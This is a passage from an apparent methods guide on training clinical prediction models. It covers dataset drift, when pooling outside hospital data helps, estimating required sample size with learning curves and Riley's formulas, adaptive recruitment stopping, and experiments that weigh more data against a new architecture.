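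Changes in coding produced the opposite result. In American lung cancer records, a new set of codes for the extent of the disease appeared in 1983. Another set replaced it in 1988 and disappeared in 2003. Each new set made the models more accurate at first. Models trained only on recent years relied on these codes, and their AUC dropped sharply when the codes disappeared. Models trained after 1988 on all available years avoided the drop. Zhou and colleagues suggest these models had also learned to predict survival from patients who lacked those codes.

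The best architecture also changed over time in some datasets. For lung cancer, colon cancer and the national COVID-19 data, boosted trees and neural networks beat logistic regression at first, but logistic regression overtook them after about four years for the cancers and seven months for COVID-19. For breast cancer and liver transplants, boosted trees kept their lead. A team that won't retrain often should therefore check whether a new architecture's advantage lasts as long as the product will be in use.

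When a model predicts what doctors will do, old records can contain answers that are no longer right. *Enhancing Antidiabetic Drug Selection Using Transformers* describes a model for choosing diabetes drugs that was more accurate when trained on the last five years of prescriptions than on the last ten. The researchers suspect this was because new drugs had become available. One form of insulin introduced in 2020 had 59 prescriptions in both the two-year and ten-year data, so its share fell from 0.23% to 0.03% with the longer period.

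In other cases, older records help only slightly. *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning* reports that a second year of training data improved its discharge model's AUC by less than 1%.

There is less evidence about equipment. Nestor and colleagues (2019), cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that the AUC for predicting deaths dropped suddenly when a hospital replaced its record system in 2008. Training on the full history and grouping raw measurements into clinical concepts largely reversed the drop. The chest X-ray models' performance stayed stable from 2010 to 2018, but the dates in that dataset are accurate only to within three years, which could hide the effect of a sudden change of scanner.

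### Predicting for trials and hospitals outside the training set

Many products have to work at hospitals that supplied no training data. RAD-DINO got worse on an outside dataset as its pretraining grew, and ConvNeXt V2's lead shrank at angiogram centres that weren't in its training data. Combining several sources might help a model learn patterns that hold everywhere, but this approach failed in its best-known test in psychiatry.

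*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) tested models that used 217 variables to predict whether a patient's schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks. The data came from five trials of antipsychotic drugs with 1,513 patients in total. Balanced accuracy, for which 0.50 is chance, averaged 0.60 on held-out patients from the same trial and 0.54 on patients from another trial. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth still gave 0.54, although the training set was at least twice as large as any single trial. A random forest gave the same pattern.

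Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the trials may have enrolled different kinds of patients or not measured the right things, or that outcomes may depend too much on the setting. In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) proposed another explanation, that the models had too many predictors for the number of patients. They drew training and test patients at random from the same 18 trials, so differences between trials could not cause poor performance. A random forest with 33 predictors had a balanced accuracy of 0.61, which fell to 0.53 when they added 104 predictors of random noise. The elastic net, a penalised regression that was Chekroud and colleagues' main model, fell from 0.58 to 0.54 with 184 noise predictors. Uninformative predictors are therefore enough to produce results as poor as those in the five trials, though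 this doesn't prove that they were the cause.

When the models used only the 33 predictors, training on more patients did improve predictions on new trials. As the training set grew from 384 to 4,384 patients, the balanced accuracy of a combination of five models rose from 0.60 to 0.63 on held-out patients from the same trials. On three trials that had supplied no training data, it rose from 0.63 to 0.68. Those three trials had no placebo group and fewer dropouts, which may have made remission easier to predict. All 21 trials tested the same two closely related drugs, so the result may not extend to other treatments. Hieronymus and colleagues varied the number of patients, not the number of trials, so the gain may not come from more varied data.

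Another study of psychosis found that predictions can transfer without combining data from different patient groups. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* reports models trained separately on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. The models predicted remission with a balanced accuracy of 62% to 69% within each group, and 64% to 66% when tested on the other group.

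Pooling data from hospitals gave a small benefit in the Netherlands. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, trained boosted trees to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within a week of leaving it. They trained one model at each of two hospitals and another on both hospitals' data, then tested all three at a third hospital. The pooled model had an AUC of 0.711, compared with 0.705 and 0.697 for the single-hospital models. It also did as well as each original hospital's own model on that hospital's patients.

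The third hospital's own model did much better, with an AUC of 0.765. The pooled model also overestimated the risk of the third hospital's heart-surgery patients about threefold, predicting 6.8% against an actual 2.2%. One of the two training hospitals does no heart surgery. Local data would therefore help the third hospital far more than another outside source, and it would need local patients to recalibrate the model either way.

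### When another source is worth adding

Whether outside data helps depends heavily on how much local data a team already has, as the formula at the start of this section predicts. Bohlen and colleagues trained models to predict deaths in intensive care at the Dresden hospital, using between 250 and 16,000 local patients. They then repeated each training run with 55,832 patients from the Boston database MIMIC-IV added. The Boston patients improved the models when there were few local patients, but beyond a certain number of local patients the models did better without them.

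| Model | Local patients beyond which the outside data stopped helping |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | about 500 |
| Explainable boosting machine (adds up a separate curve for each measurement) | about 1,250 |
| XGBoost | about 4,250 |

The architecture therefore affects how useful the outside data is. With 2,000 local patients, adding the American data would improve XGBoost, which needs more data, but make logistic regression worse. At the XGBoost threshold, the American patients still outnumbered the local ones by 13 to one. Giving local patients more weight, or using the outside data only for pretraining, might keep the outside data useful at larger local sample sizes.

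Data from other hospitals is less useful when the outcome depends on how a hospital works. When Bohlen and colleagues moved models from Boston to Dresden without retraining, the AUC fell by 0.06 to 0.10 for predicting death and by 0.15 to 0.20 for predicting a long stay, which depends partly on discharge policy. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* describes a similar failure in a model that predicts whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. The model, trained on data from many institutions, did much worse at one hospital, while models built there with the same method and variables did well. The researchers point to local differences in beds, staffing and care protocols.

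How common a disease is and how hard it is to detect also matter. In the chest X-ray study, adding a second hospital's data tended to do more harm when the disease was less common there than at the original hospital. But prevalence alone did not determine the effect. Pneumonia and an enlarged heart both varied widely in prevalence between collections, yet adding a second collection usually made the network worse at detecting pneumonia and almost always made it better at detecting an enlarged heart. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network relies less on the shortcut.

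Whether to add outside data also depends on where the team will use the model. Shen and colleagues showed this with census data by training models to predict income on 4,000 South Dakota residents, then adding 12,000 California residents to the training set. For logistic regression, the added data lowered accuracy in South Dakota by 2.5 percentage points but raised it from 76.8% to 78.4% on a test set drawn from both states. XGBoost was the only one of five models whose accuracy in South Dakota did not fall significantly, perhaps because it can learn different patterns for different groups. A hospital building a model for its own patients could therefore be right to turn down outside data, even if a company selling a model to many hospitals should buy it.

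## Estimating how much data a product needs

Before a team pays for more data, it needs to know roughly how many patients its model must train on to be accurate enough for the product. Arbet and colleagues describe two ways to estimate this. A team with a few hundred labelled patients can plot a learning curve from their data and extend it to larger training sets. A team with none can use a formula based on assumptions about the predictors and the model.

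*Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a review of 119 studies from July 2020, found that only nine justified their number of patients. Of the 94 studies that gave enough detail to check, 73% had fewer patients than the recommended minimum.

### Drawing and fitting the curve

For a single model, the learning-curve method has seven steps:

1. Choose the performance measure, the target value and the patients the product is for.
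2. Set aside a test set of those patients and never train on it.
3. Choose several training sizes, each about twice the last, and draw many random subsets of each size.
4. Train the model on every subset with the full recipe, including any tuning, and average the test results at each size.
5. Fit the power law to the averages, giving the larger sizes more weight.
6. Solve the fitted formula for the number of patients at the target.
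7. Calculate an interval around that number.

For step 3, Silvey and Liu drew ten subsets at each size, while Figueroa, Zeng-Treitler and colleagues averaged 100 runs in *Predicting sample size required for classification performance* (2012).

The weights in step 5 are Figueroa and colleagues' main change to a 2003 method by Mukherjee and colleagues, which weighted all training sizes equally. Figueroa and colleagues reasoned that results at larger sizes better predict performance with more data. If a team has m training sizes, the smallest gets a weight of 1/m, the next 2/m, and so on up to 1.

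Step 6 rearranges the learning-curve formula, error = c + a·n^(−b), to give

n = (a / (target error − c))^(1/b)

*Addressing the Challenge of Defining Valid Proteomic Biomarkers and Classifiers* fitted the curve 1 − AUC = 0.03 + 1.39·n^(−0.716) to results from protein measurements, where n is the number of training samples. On this curve, an AUC of 0.90 needs 65 samples. By the same formula, an AUC of 0.95 would need about 370. The number also depends on the performance measure, since 90% accuracy on the same data needed 75 samples. *Machine Learning for Diagnosis of Hematologic Diseases in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* used a similar fit on spine scans and estimated that 85% accuracy would need more than 553 training samples.

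For step 7, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted two extra curves, through the lower and upper quartiles of the results at each size. Figueroa and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval from the fit itself. Both methods give a range for performance at a given size. The team also needs a range for the number of patients, which it can get by refitting the curve to many resampled versions of its data and solving for n each time. Some of the refitted curves may never reach the target, and the team should report how many.

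### A worked estimate

Suppose a team has records of 3,000 patients and sets aside 1,000 of them, including 200 with the outcome, as a test set. It trains a model on subsets of the other 2,000 and gets average AUCs of 0.761, 0.785, 0.803 and 0.817 with 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 patients. The fitted curve is

AUC = 0.86 − 0.9·n^(−0.4)

The first number is the ceiling, which corresponds to a floor of 0.14 in 1 − AUC.

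To reach an AUC of 0.84, the team needs (0.9/0.02)^2.5, or about 13,600 patients. An AUC of 0.85 needs (0.9/0.01)^2.5, or about 77,000. Halving the gap between the target and the ceiling multiplies the number of patients needed by 5.7, so going from 0.84 to 0.85 requires more than 60,000 extra patients.

These figures depend on the curve's ceiling, which the data barely determine. The four curves in the table have different ceilings, but all agree with the team's results to within 0.0015.

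| Ceiling | Fitted AUC at 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 patients | Patients needed for 0.83 | For 0.84 | For 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.760, 0.786, 0.804, 0.816 | 8,800 | never | never |
| 0.85 | 0.761, 0.786, 0.804, 0.817 | 5,800 | 25,100 | never |
| 0.86 | 0.761, 0.785, 0.803, 0.817 | 4,900 | 13,600 | 77,000 |
| 0.88 | 0.762, 0.784, 0.803, 0.817 | 4,200 | 8,700 | 22,300 |

The team can't tell these curves apart because, with 200 events among 1,000 test patients, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.02, more than ten times the differences between the curves. Testing every model on the same patients cancels some of that error when the team compares training-set sizes, but an unusually easy test set would still raise the whole curve and its ceiling. Even with 4,000 training patients, the highest and lowest of the four curves would differ by only 0.005.

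The team can therefore reasonably plan for a target of 0.83, since every curve reaches it with between 4,200 and 8,800 patients. The team should not promise a customer 0.85. If the product needs 0.85, the team should first look for a way to raise the ceiling, such as a new measurement.

### Gaussian-process curves

In *Sample size determination via learning-type curves*, Dayimu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2023) measured how the estimated ceiling changes as a pilot grows. They used logistic regression with nine clinical variables to predict death within five years among 1,978 people with breast cancer. They then fitted the curve in two ways, as if they had fewer patients.

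The first was nonlinear least squares, which finds the single power law that best fits the results. The second was a Gaussian process, which treats the power law as the most likely shape but allows the true curve to deviate from it. It assumes that these deviations are similar at similar training sizes and less closely related as the sizes move apart. It also uses a prior distribution for each of the three parameters in the formula, which makes extreme values unlikely unless the data strongly support them.

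| Patients in the pilot | Ceiling by least squares (standard error) | Ceiling by Gaussian process (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.72 (0.72) | 0.75 (0.013) |
| 150 | 1.00 (over 850,000) | 0.79 (0.023) |
| 300 | 0.81 (0.29) | 0.80 (0.009) |
| 600 | 0.76 (0.035) | 0.76 (0.004) |
| 1,200 | 0.76 (0.014) | 0.77 (0.003) |
| 1,978 | 0.76 (0.003) | 0.76 (0.002) |

With 150 patients, least squares estimated the maximum AUC at 1.00, but the standard error was so large that the data did not usefully limit it. A team that ignored the standard error might have started collecting data to reach an AUC of 0.80, which Dayimu and colleagues concluded was not feasible with this model.

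The Gaussian process gave steadier estimates, but its standard errors were too small. With 300 patients, it estimated a ceiling of 0.80, more than four standard errors above the final 0.76. Another fit in the paper's appendix, with apparently identical settings, put the ceiling at 0.86. One likely reason for the small standard errors is that the method treats results from many overlapping subsets as if they contained more information than 300 patients can provide.

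Dayimu and colleagues also forecast from 50 patients to 1,640 in a second breast cancer dataset. They made each forecast with and without anchoring, their term for using the first dataset to inform the forecast. To anchor the least squares fit, they took the scale and exponent from the first dataset and estimated only the ceiling from the 50 patients. For the Gaussian process, they used the estimates from the first dataset as priors for the second.

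| Method | AUC for death within five years (95% interval) | Equivalent score for survival time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.23) | 0.83 (0.49 to 1.16) |
| Least squares, anchored | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian process | 0.74 (0.69 to 0.79) | 0.61 (0.54 to 0.68) |
| Gaussian process, anchored | 0.73 (0.72 to 0.73) | 0.70 (0.69 to 0.70) |
| Observed with 1,640 patients | 0.76 (0.70 to 0.81) | 0.69 (0.64 to 0.73) |

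The Gaussian process did much better than least squares, even though only about five of the 50 patients would have died within five years. Its advantage probably comes mostly from the priors, because at 33 times the pilot's size its forecast depends almost not at all on the observed results. Anchoring improved the Gaussian process's forecast for survival time but made its intervals implausibly narrow. Anchoring made least squares worse, probably because all the chance variation in a tiny sample then affected the estimate of the ceiling.

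A team with a small pilot and a similar public dataset should therefore prefer the anchored Gaussian process, but treat the width of its interval as a minimum. With several hundred patients or more, the two methods give similar answers.

### How accurate forecasts have been

Figueroa and colleagues tested their forecasts on 12 learning curves for a simple classifier. Eight curves were for sorting sentences from hospital discharge summaries by the patient's smoking status, and four were for an artificial waveform task. They fitted the power law 568 times, starting with 80 labelled cases and adding 16 at a time, and compared each forecast with the accuracy they measured on larger training sets.

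The average forecast error on each curve ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points when the fit was weighted, and from 0.3 to 2.6 when it wasn't. For most curves, the error fell below one point once the fit included about 200 cases, though one curve needed 560. The worst single forecast was off by 11 points. Mukherjee and colleagues report that their unweighted forecasts were off by between 1% and 7% on gene-activity datasets of 53 to 280 samples.

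A team with only 200 labelled cases is unlikely to do as well. Figueroa and colleagues averaged each point over 100 runs, drew the training cases from thousands of labelled sentences, and tested on 1,000 or more others, so their points at small sizes were much less noisy than a real pilot's. They also measured how well the curve predicts accuracy, which is easier than predicting the number of patients needed. In the worked example, a one-point error in AUC is the difference between needing 13,600 patients and needing 77,000.

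### Judging a plateau by eye

Some teams look for the point where the learning curve levels off instead of fitting a formula to it. Zaloumis, Rajasekhar and Simpson (2025) demonstrate this for malaria research in *How to use learning curves to evaluate the sample size*. Based on a real study, they simulated the activity of 5,061 parasite genes in 1,043 samples and linked five of the genes to slow clearance of the infection after treatment. They then trained two models on 20 to 835 samples to predict slow clearance.

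The better model combined a support vector machine with a method for condensing the genes into a few summary variables. With five-fold cross-validation, its balanced error rate (the average of its error rates for slow and fast infections) changed as follows.

| Training samples | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 | 835 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 46.2% | 38.6% | 31.4% | 23.8% | 20.4% | 16.1% | 16.6% |
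| Training error | 0.0% | 2.6% | 7.6% | 3.8% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Cross-validation gave a smoother curve than a single split into training and test data. With the single split, the error rose from 28% to 38% as the training set grew from 80 to 160 samples. A team that had used only that split might have concluded that more data was harmful.

The results of Zaloumis and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that more than 835 samples would be unlikely to reduce the error much. The apparent plateau is based on the last step, from 640 to 835 samples, which is much less than a doubling, and the error at 835 ranged from 12.4% to 22.7% across the five folds. A power law with no floor, drawn through the first and last results, passes within 2.5 percentage points of all the others and predicts an error of about 14% with 1,670 samples. By the tutorial's own rule, the wide gap between training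 and test error also suggests that more data could help.

The tutorial includes an example statement that teams could adapt for a study protocol or grant application. It lists the models, the data source, the largest size tested, and the error at that size with its range across the folds. But it gives 835 as the minimum sample size, although 640 samples did equally well. A team should add a fitted forecast and its interval, and Zaloumis and colleagues suggest fitting a curve to explore larger sizes.

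### Formula-based minimum sizes

A team that hasn't collected any data can start with formulas that Richard Riley and colleagues published in 2019 and 2020. They give the smallest number of patients with which a regression model should avoid serious overfitting and estimate the overall risk precisely. They don't give the number needed to reach a particular AUC.

The main formula uses the calibration slope, which measures whether predictions are too extreme. The slope comes from comparing predicted and actual risks on the log-odds scale, and its ideal value is 1. An overfitted model has a slope below 1, because it gives high-risk patients too high a risk and low-risk patients too low a risk. If there is no other error, a predicted risk of 90% should really be 88% when the slope is 0.9, and 75% when it is 0.5. For a target slope S, the minimum number of patients is

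n = P / ((S − 1)·ln(1 − R²/S))

Here P is the number of coefficients the team will consider, and R² (the Cox-Snell version, which works for yes-or-no outcomes) measures how much of the variation in the outcome the model should explain. Doubling the number of coefficients doubles the number of patients needed. The team also needs more patients when the predictors are weak, because random noise then makes up more of what the model learns.

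*A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts complications in women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. The model has ten coefficients and an expected AUC of 0.76, and the overall risk of complications is 68%. With an R² of about 0.177, a target calibration slope of 0.9 requires 456 women. Estimating the overall risk to within five percentage points requires (1.96/0.05)² × 0.68 × 0.32, or 335 women. Meeting both targets therefore requires the larger number, 456.

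Riley and colleagues then tested what happens with 456 women. They took 100,000 simulated patients whose true risks they knew, because a logistic regression had generated those risks. They drew 1,000 training sets, trained each type of model on every set, and measured its performance on the 100,000 patients.

| Model trained on 456 women | Average calibration slope | Chance of a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 | Average AUC |
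|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.89 | 36% | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients (Bayesian ridge) | 1.00 | 50% | 0.74 |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 1.63 | 0% | 0.72 |
| Random forest, deep trees | 0.62 | 0% | 0.69 |
| Gradient boosting, deep trees | 0.22 | 0% | 0.67 |

The formula predicts the average slope over many possible training sets, and it did so almost exactly for ordinary logistic regression. But a team has only one training set, and nearly two-thirds of the sets gave a slope outside 0.9 to 1.1. The penalised regression needed about 1,000 women, more than twice the formula's minimum, for a 90% chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15.

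The formula is poorly suited to flexible models because it relies on standard regression theory and a fixed number of coefficients. A random forest has no equivalent of P, since the number of splits in its trees depends on the data and the settings. For such models, Riley and colleagues recommend simulation, starting from the formula's minimum and trying other sizes. The team must supply a plausible reference model and realistic predictor values, but it can then test any type of model and any performance measure.

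The simulation probably exaggerates the weakness of the flexible models. The true risks came from a logistic regression with no interactions, so the regression models already had the right form. The boosted trees were also unusually deep for such a small dataset. Their average slope was 0.18 with 75 women and 0.22 with 456, which suggests the settings were a bigger problem than the number of patients. A team could correct a poor slope by recalibrating the model on a separate sample, though this wouldn't improve its AUC.

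### Stopping recruitment when the model is stable

A team that is still recruiting can check its model as patients arrive instead of relying on one estimate made at the start. Christodoulou, van Smeden and colleagues (2021) propose this approach in *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models*. The team first uses Riley's formula to estimate the required sample size and see whether the study is feasible. It trains the first model well before recruiting that many patients, then retrains after each new batch.

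At every check, the team uses bootstrapping to estimate how well the model would do on new patients. They retrain it on many random resamples of the data and test each version on the original data. They stop collecting data when the calibration slope is at least 0.9 and the optimism in AUC is at most 0.02 on two checks in a row. Requiring two checks reduces the risk of stopping because of a lucky batch.

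Christodoulou and colleagues tested the method on existing records of women with ovarian tumours and patients with suspected coronary artery disease. They started with 100 patients, added 50 at a time, and repeated the process 500 times with the patients in different random orders.

| | Ovarian cancer | Coronary artery disease |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients in the model | 7 | 12 |
| Minimum from Riley's formula | 314 | 669 |
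| Median patients at stopping | 450 | 850 |
| Median patients if optimism must be at most 0.01 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Median AUC at first stopping rule | 0.916 | 0.717 |

The stopping point also depends on modelling choices. Allowing curved effects for measurements such as age raised the number of patients needed by 20% to 29%. A correction that shrinks the coefficients cut the number needed from 450 to 250 for ovarian cancer under the first rule, but made no difference for coronary disease under the stricter one. A fixed formula can account for extra coefficients, but not easily for such corrections.

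This rule only detects when a model has become stable, so a model can meet it without being good enough. The coronary model met it with an AUC of about 0.72, which may be too low for a product, and adding patients may not raise it enough. A team with a target AUC should also fit the learning curve at each check and stop early if the target looks out of reach.

The method works best when outcomes are known quickly, as with a diagnosis or a complication soon after surgery. It can also save work on old records that need cleaning or labelling. For these records, Christodoulou and colleagues advise starting with the most recent patients and working backwards, so that the team doesn't stop before using its newest data.

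### Why calibration and subgroups can need more patients

AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can level off while the predicted risks are still unreliable. In the coronary study, increasing the training set from 300 to 1,500 patients raised the median AUC only slightly, from 0.706 to 0.719, but raised the calibration slope from 0.77 to 0.95. A team that watched only the AUC might have stopped at 300 patients, with a model whose predictions were clearly too extreme.

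Estimating an individual patient's risk takes even more data. In the pre-eclampsia simulation, logistic regression trained on 456 women had an AUC within about 0.01 of the best possible. But the risk it predicted for the same woman varied with the training set, and the 95% range was 25 percentage points wide on average. The width should be roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, so reducing it to ten points would take about 2,850 women. A product needs this precision if it shows doctors a percentage, but may not if it only sorts a waiting list.

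Estimating risk within subgroups raises the total number of patients needed because each subgroup contains only some of them. If 20% of a subgroup have the outcome, the team needs 246 patients from that subgroup to estimate its average risk to within five percentage points, according to Riley's formula for overall risk. If the subgroup makes up 5% of all patients, the team has to recruit about 4,900 in total or recruit a larger share from the subgroup. Checking whether the model ranks patients correctly within the subgroup would take even more patients.

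Some measures can make a small dataset look adequate. Riley and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which credits a model for patients it correctly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those it selects wrongly. With only 75 women, logistic regression achieved 88% of the highest possible net benefit. But treating every woman would also have achieved 88%, because most had a risk above the 50% threshold for treatment. A team should compare its model with such simple policies before deciding it has enough data.

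### What regulators ask for

Regulators have so far asked companies to justify their data instead of requiring a fixed number of patients. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published principles calling for training and test data that represent the intended patients and are of adequate size, but they didn't define an adequate size.

The more detailed American document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance on applications to market AI-enabled devices and on managing the devices throughout their life. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it one of its top priorities for the next 12 months. A company preparing an application should check whether the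 final version has replaced the draft.

A learning curve with its interval would be a reasonable way to justify the size of a training set, but it doesn't show that the patients are representative. If the training and test patients come from the same hospital, the curve estimates how much the model would improve there with more data. It can't predict a drop in accuracy at a new hospital, such as the one the epilepsy model had in London.

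A team whose product will be sold to many hospitals should keep data from a few hospitals out of training and plot a second learning curve for those patients. If the internal curve rises and the external one stays flat, more patients from the same training hospitals won't improve performance at new ones. The external test set also has to be large enough to detect a real difference. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) covers that calculation.

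## Designing an experiment that compares more data with a better architecture

Architecture rankings change so often between datasets that a team can't rely on a published ranking or break-even factor. It can measure both options on its own patients' data with a crossed experiment, which trains every candidate model at every training-set size. The hospital team with 5,000 labelled scans can't measure the gain from doubling to 10,000, but it can measure the gains from the last few doublings and from a new architecture at each size.

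### The protocol

1. Before training anything, write down the performance measure, the smallest gain worth paying for and every other choice that could affect the result. Borst and colleagues list seven things to fix or justify in advance: the data and labels, the split, the preprocessing, the model's settings, the optimisation (including which saved version of the model counts), the rule for turning outputs into predictions, and the scoring.
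2. Split the data by patient. Lock away an internal test set, and an external one from a hospital that supplies no training data.
3. Choose two to four models. One should be the current architecture with the new architecture's training recipe, so that the recipe doesn't get counted as part of the architecture.
4. Choose five or six training sizes, each double the last. With 5,000 scans these could be 313, 625, 1,250, 2,500 and 5,000.
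5. Draw about five separate chains of nested subsets. Train each model once on every subset, with a new random seed each time.
6. Tune each model separately at each size, with the same number of trials.
7. Use the same rule everywhere for deciding when training ends.
8. Score all the finished models on both test sets in one session, and save every prediction.

Three models, five sizes and five chains make 75 runs. If training time is proportional to the number of scans, these take as long as 29 runs on the full dataset. Tuning with 20 trials for each model and size adds 300 runs, equivalent to about 116 full-dataset runs, so tuning uses most of the computing time.

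The pathology study *ConceptM³oE* (2026) used a similar design. It trained three models on 50, 100, 150 and 164 cases, with five random subsets at each size, and used the same validation and test sets for every size. But two random subsets of 150 from a pool of 164 share about 137 cases on average, so the results at the larger sizes vary less than they would with new patients. The hospital team has the same problem at 5,000 scans, where all five chains contain the same patients and only the seeds differ.

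### What to estimate

The table gives invented but plausible results for the hospital team, as average AUCs on the internal test set.

| Model | 313 scans | 625 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current network, current recipe | 0.638 | 0.696 | 0.741 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| Current network, new recipe | 0.650 | 0.705 | 0.748 | 0.780 | 0.804 |
| New network, new recipe | 0.674 | 0.724 | 0.762 | 0.790 | 0.812 |

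The team needs four quantities from it. For the first three, "old" and "new" are the two networks trained with the same recipe:

gain from doubling = AUC(old, 2n) − AUC(old, n)

gain from architecture = AUC(new, n) − AUC(old, n)

interaction = [AUC(new, 2n) − AUC(new, n)] − [AUC(old, 2n) − AUC(old, n)]

With n = 2,500, doubling the data adds 0.024 and changing the architecture adds 0.010. The new network gains slightly less from the extra scans than the old one, 0.022 compared with 0.024, so the interaction is −0.002.

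Both rows come from curves with the same floor (0.12) and exponent (0.4), and the new network has about 10% less reducible error at every size. Its lead in AUC shrinks as the training set grows because there is less error left to reduce. The shrinking lead does not mean that the new network makes poorer use of data.

The fourth quantity, the break-even data factor, doesn't have this problem. At 2,500 scans the new network's AUC is 0.790, which is 10/24 of the way from the old network's 0.780 at 2,500 scans to its 0.804 at 5,000. That is 0.42 of a doubling, so the factor is 2^0.42, about 1.3. The same calculation against the current network with its current recipe gives about 1.5 for the new network and recipe together. The team can measure the factor at 2,500 scans without a forecast, but at 5,000 it has no larger training set to compare with and must extend a fitted curve.

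A bootstrap gives an interval for the factor:

1. Draw test patients at random with replacement, keeping all of a patient's images together, until the sample is as large as the original test set.
2. Draw five of the five subset chains in the same way, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Recalculate every AUC from the saved predictions, using the same patients and chains for all the models.
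4. Recalculate the break-even factor.
5. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In some resamples, the old network may never reach the new one's AUC. The team should count these resamples as very large factors and report how many there were, because dropping them would make extra data look more effective than it is.

### Equal tuning and equal pretraining

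Equal tuning effort means running the same number of trials for each model at each training-set size, over a range of settings wide enough to include good ones for both. Settings that work well with 5,000 scans may work poorly with 313. If a team tunes only on the full dataset and reuses those settings for smaller training sets, the models trained on less data perform worse than they should. The learning curve then looks too steep, which overstates the value of extra data. Tuning only the new network overstates the value of its architecture instead.

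*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) treats tuning as part of the learning method, as long as it uses only training data. Validation patients then count towards the training-set size, n, but many learning curves leave them out. The main split in Zhu and colleagues' study of CT reconstruction has 1,225 validation volumes. If they used all of these to choose the best version of the network trained on 250 volumes, the lowest point on their curve depended on nearly 1,500 volumes. A team can avoid this by setting aside a fixed share of each training subset, say a fifth, for validation.

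Pretraining can give one model an advantage. Before Ilse and colleagues trained on any Mayo Clinic images, MI2 had been pretrained on about 500,000 chest X-rays and 3.3 million other medical images, and RAD-DINO on about 840,000 chest X-rays. To compare architectures, a team should train both from scratch or pretrain both on the same collection with the same objective. If it only wants to know which public model to build on, it can use each model's published weights, but should describe the result as a comparison of architecture and pretraining combined. It also has to check that no test patient appears in either pretraining collection, because overlap is a real risk with public datasets.

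### How long to train

The rule for when to stop training can change the slope of the learning curve. Studies have used three main rules, and under each, something besides the number of cases also varies.

| Rule | Study | What changes with the training-set size |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of iterations (updates to the network's weights) | Lau and colleagues, 8,000 iterations | Each case appears five times as often with 20% of the data as with all of it |
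| Same number of passes through the data | Ilse and colleagues, 15 passes for MI2 | About 350 iterations with 30,000 images, 41,000 with 3.5 million |
| Train until validation results stop improving | Zhu and colleagues | Computing time, and how precisely the rule finds the best stopping point |

Training for a fixed number of iterations can bias the comparison in either direction. A network trained on few cases may start to memorise them, which exaggerates the benefit of more data, while one trained on many may not have finished learning, which understates it. Lau and colleagues used early stopping in their main comparison but switched it off for their learning curves. They kept other safeguards against memorisation, including a penalty on large weights.

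Training each model for the same number of passes over its dataset usually favours the larger datasets, because they get far more iterations. Longer training may therefore explain part of the gain that Ilse and colleagues found with more images.

Training until performance on the validation set plateaus comes closest to measuring how good the model can get with n cases, which is what a team wants to know. Zhu and colleagues chose this approach because they expected equal iterations to overtrain models on the small subsets and undertrain models on the large ones. However, it takes a lot of computing, and their six runs used about 2,300 hours of processor time. A small validation set also gives noisy results, which can end training too early.

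In practice, the team can give every run the same generous step limit, check the validation result at regular intervals and keep the best version. Compton and colleagues allowed 20,000 steps, checked every 500 and stopped after ten checks without improvement, and their networks levelled off well before the limit. The team should also double the limit for one run at the smallest size and one at the largest. If either result improves noticeably, the limit was too low. If the learning rate falls on a fixed schedule, that schedule has to end near the plateau, or the best saved version will come from before the learning rate has finished falling.

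### Separating size from composition

If the hospital team can buy scans from other hospitals, it needs to know whether any change comes from having more scans or from having different ones. Three training sets can separate the two:

- A: 2,500 of its own scans
- B: 1,250 of its own and 1,250 from several other hospitals
- C: 2,500 of its own and 2,500 from the same other hospitals

A and B are the same size, so the difference in AUC between them is the effect of composition. The difference between B and C, which have the same mixture, is the effect of size. The two add up to the difference between A and C, which is the total effect of the purchase. If the change in composition lowers AUC by 0.010 and the increase in size raises it by 0.015, the purchase gains only 0.005, and choosing more similar hospitals might help more than buying more scans. As with any pooled data, the team should calculate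 the AUC for each hospital separately.

A size-matched comparison can reverse the apparent value of a larger pool. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) trained five kinds of network on two collections of eye photographs and tested them on a third. The average AUC was 0.695 with all the pooled images and 0.712 when the researchers cut the pool to the size of the smaller collection. The smaller pool also scored about 0.010 higher than training on one collection. These gaps are no larger than the spread between seeds, so the study doesn't show that the extra images did harm, but it gives no sign that they helped. Every version scored at chance on one of the test collections, which brings the averages closer together.

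That study also shows why AUC alone isn't enough here. On another test collection, RIM-ONE DL, training on two sources raised sensitivity from 0.798 to 0.916 but cut specificity (the share of healthy eyes the network correctly clears) from 0.416 to 0.245. A clinic that kept the old decision threshold would have referred many more healthy patients.

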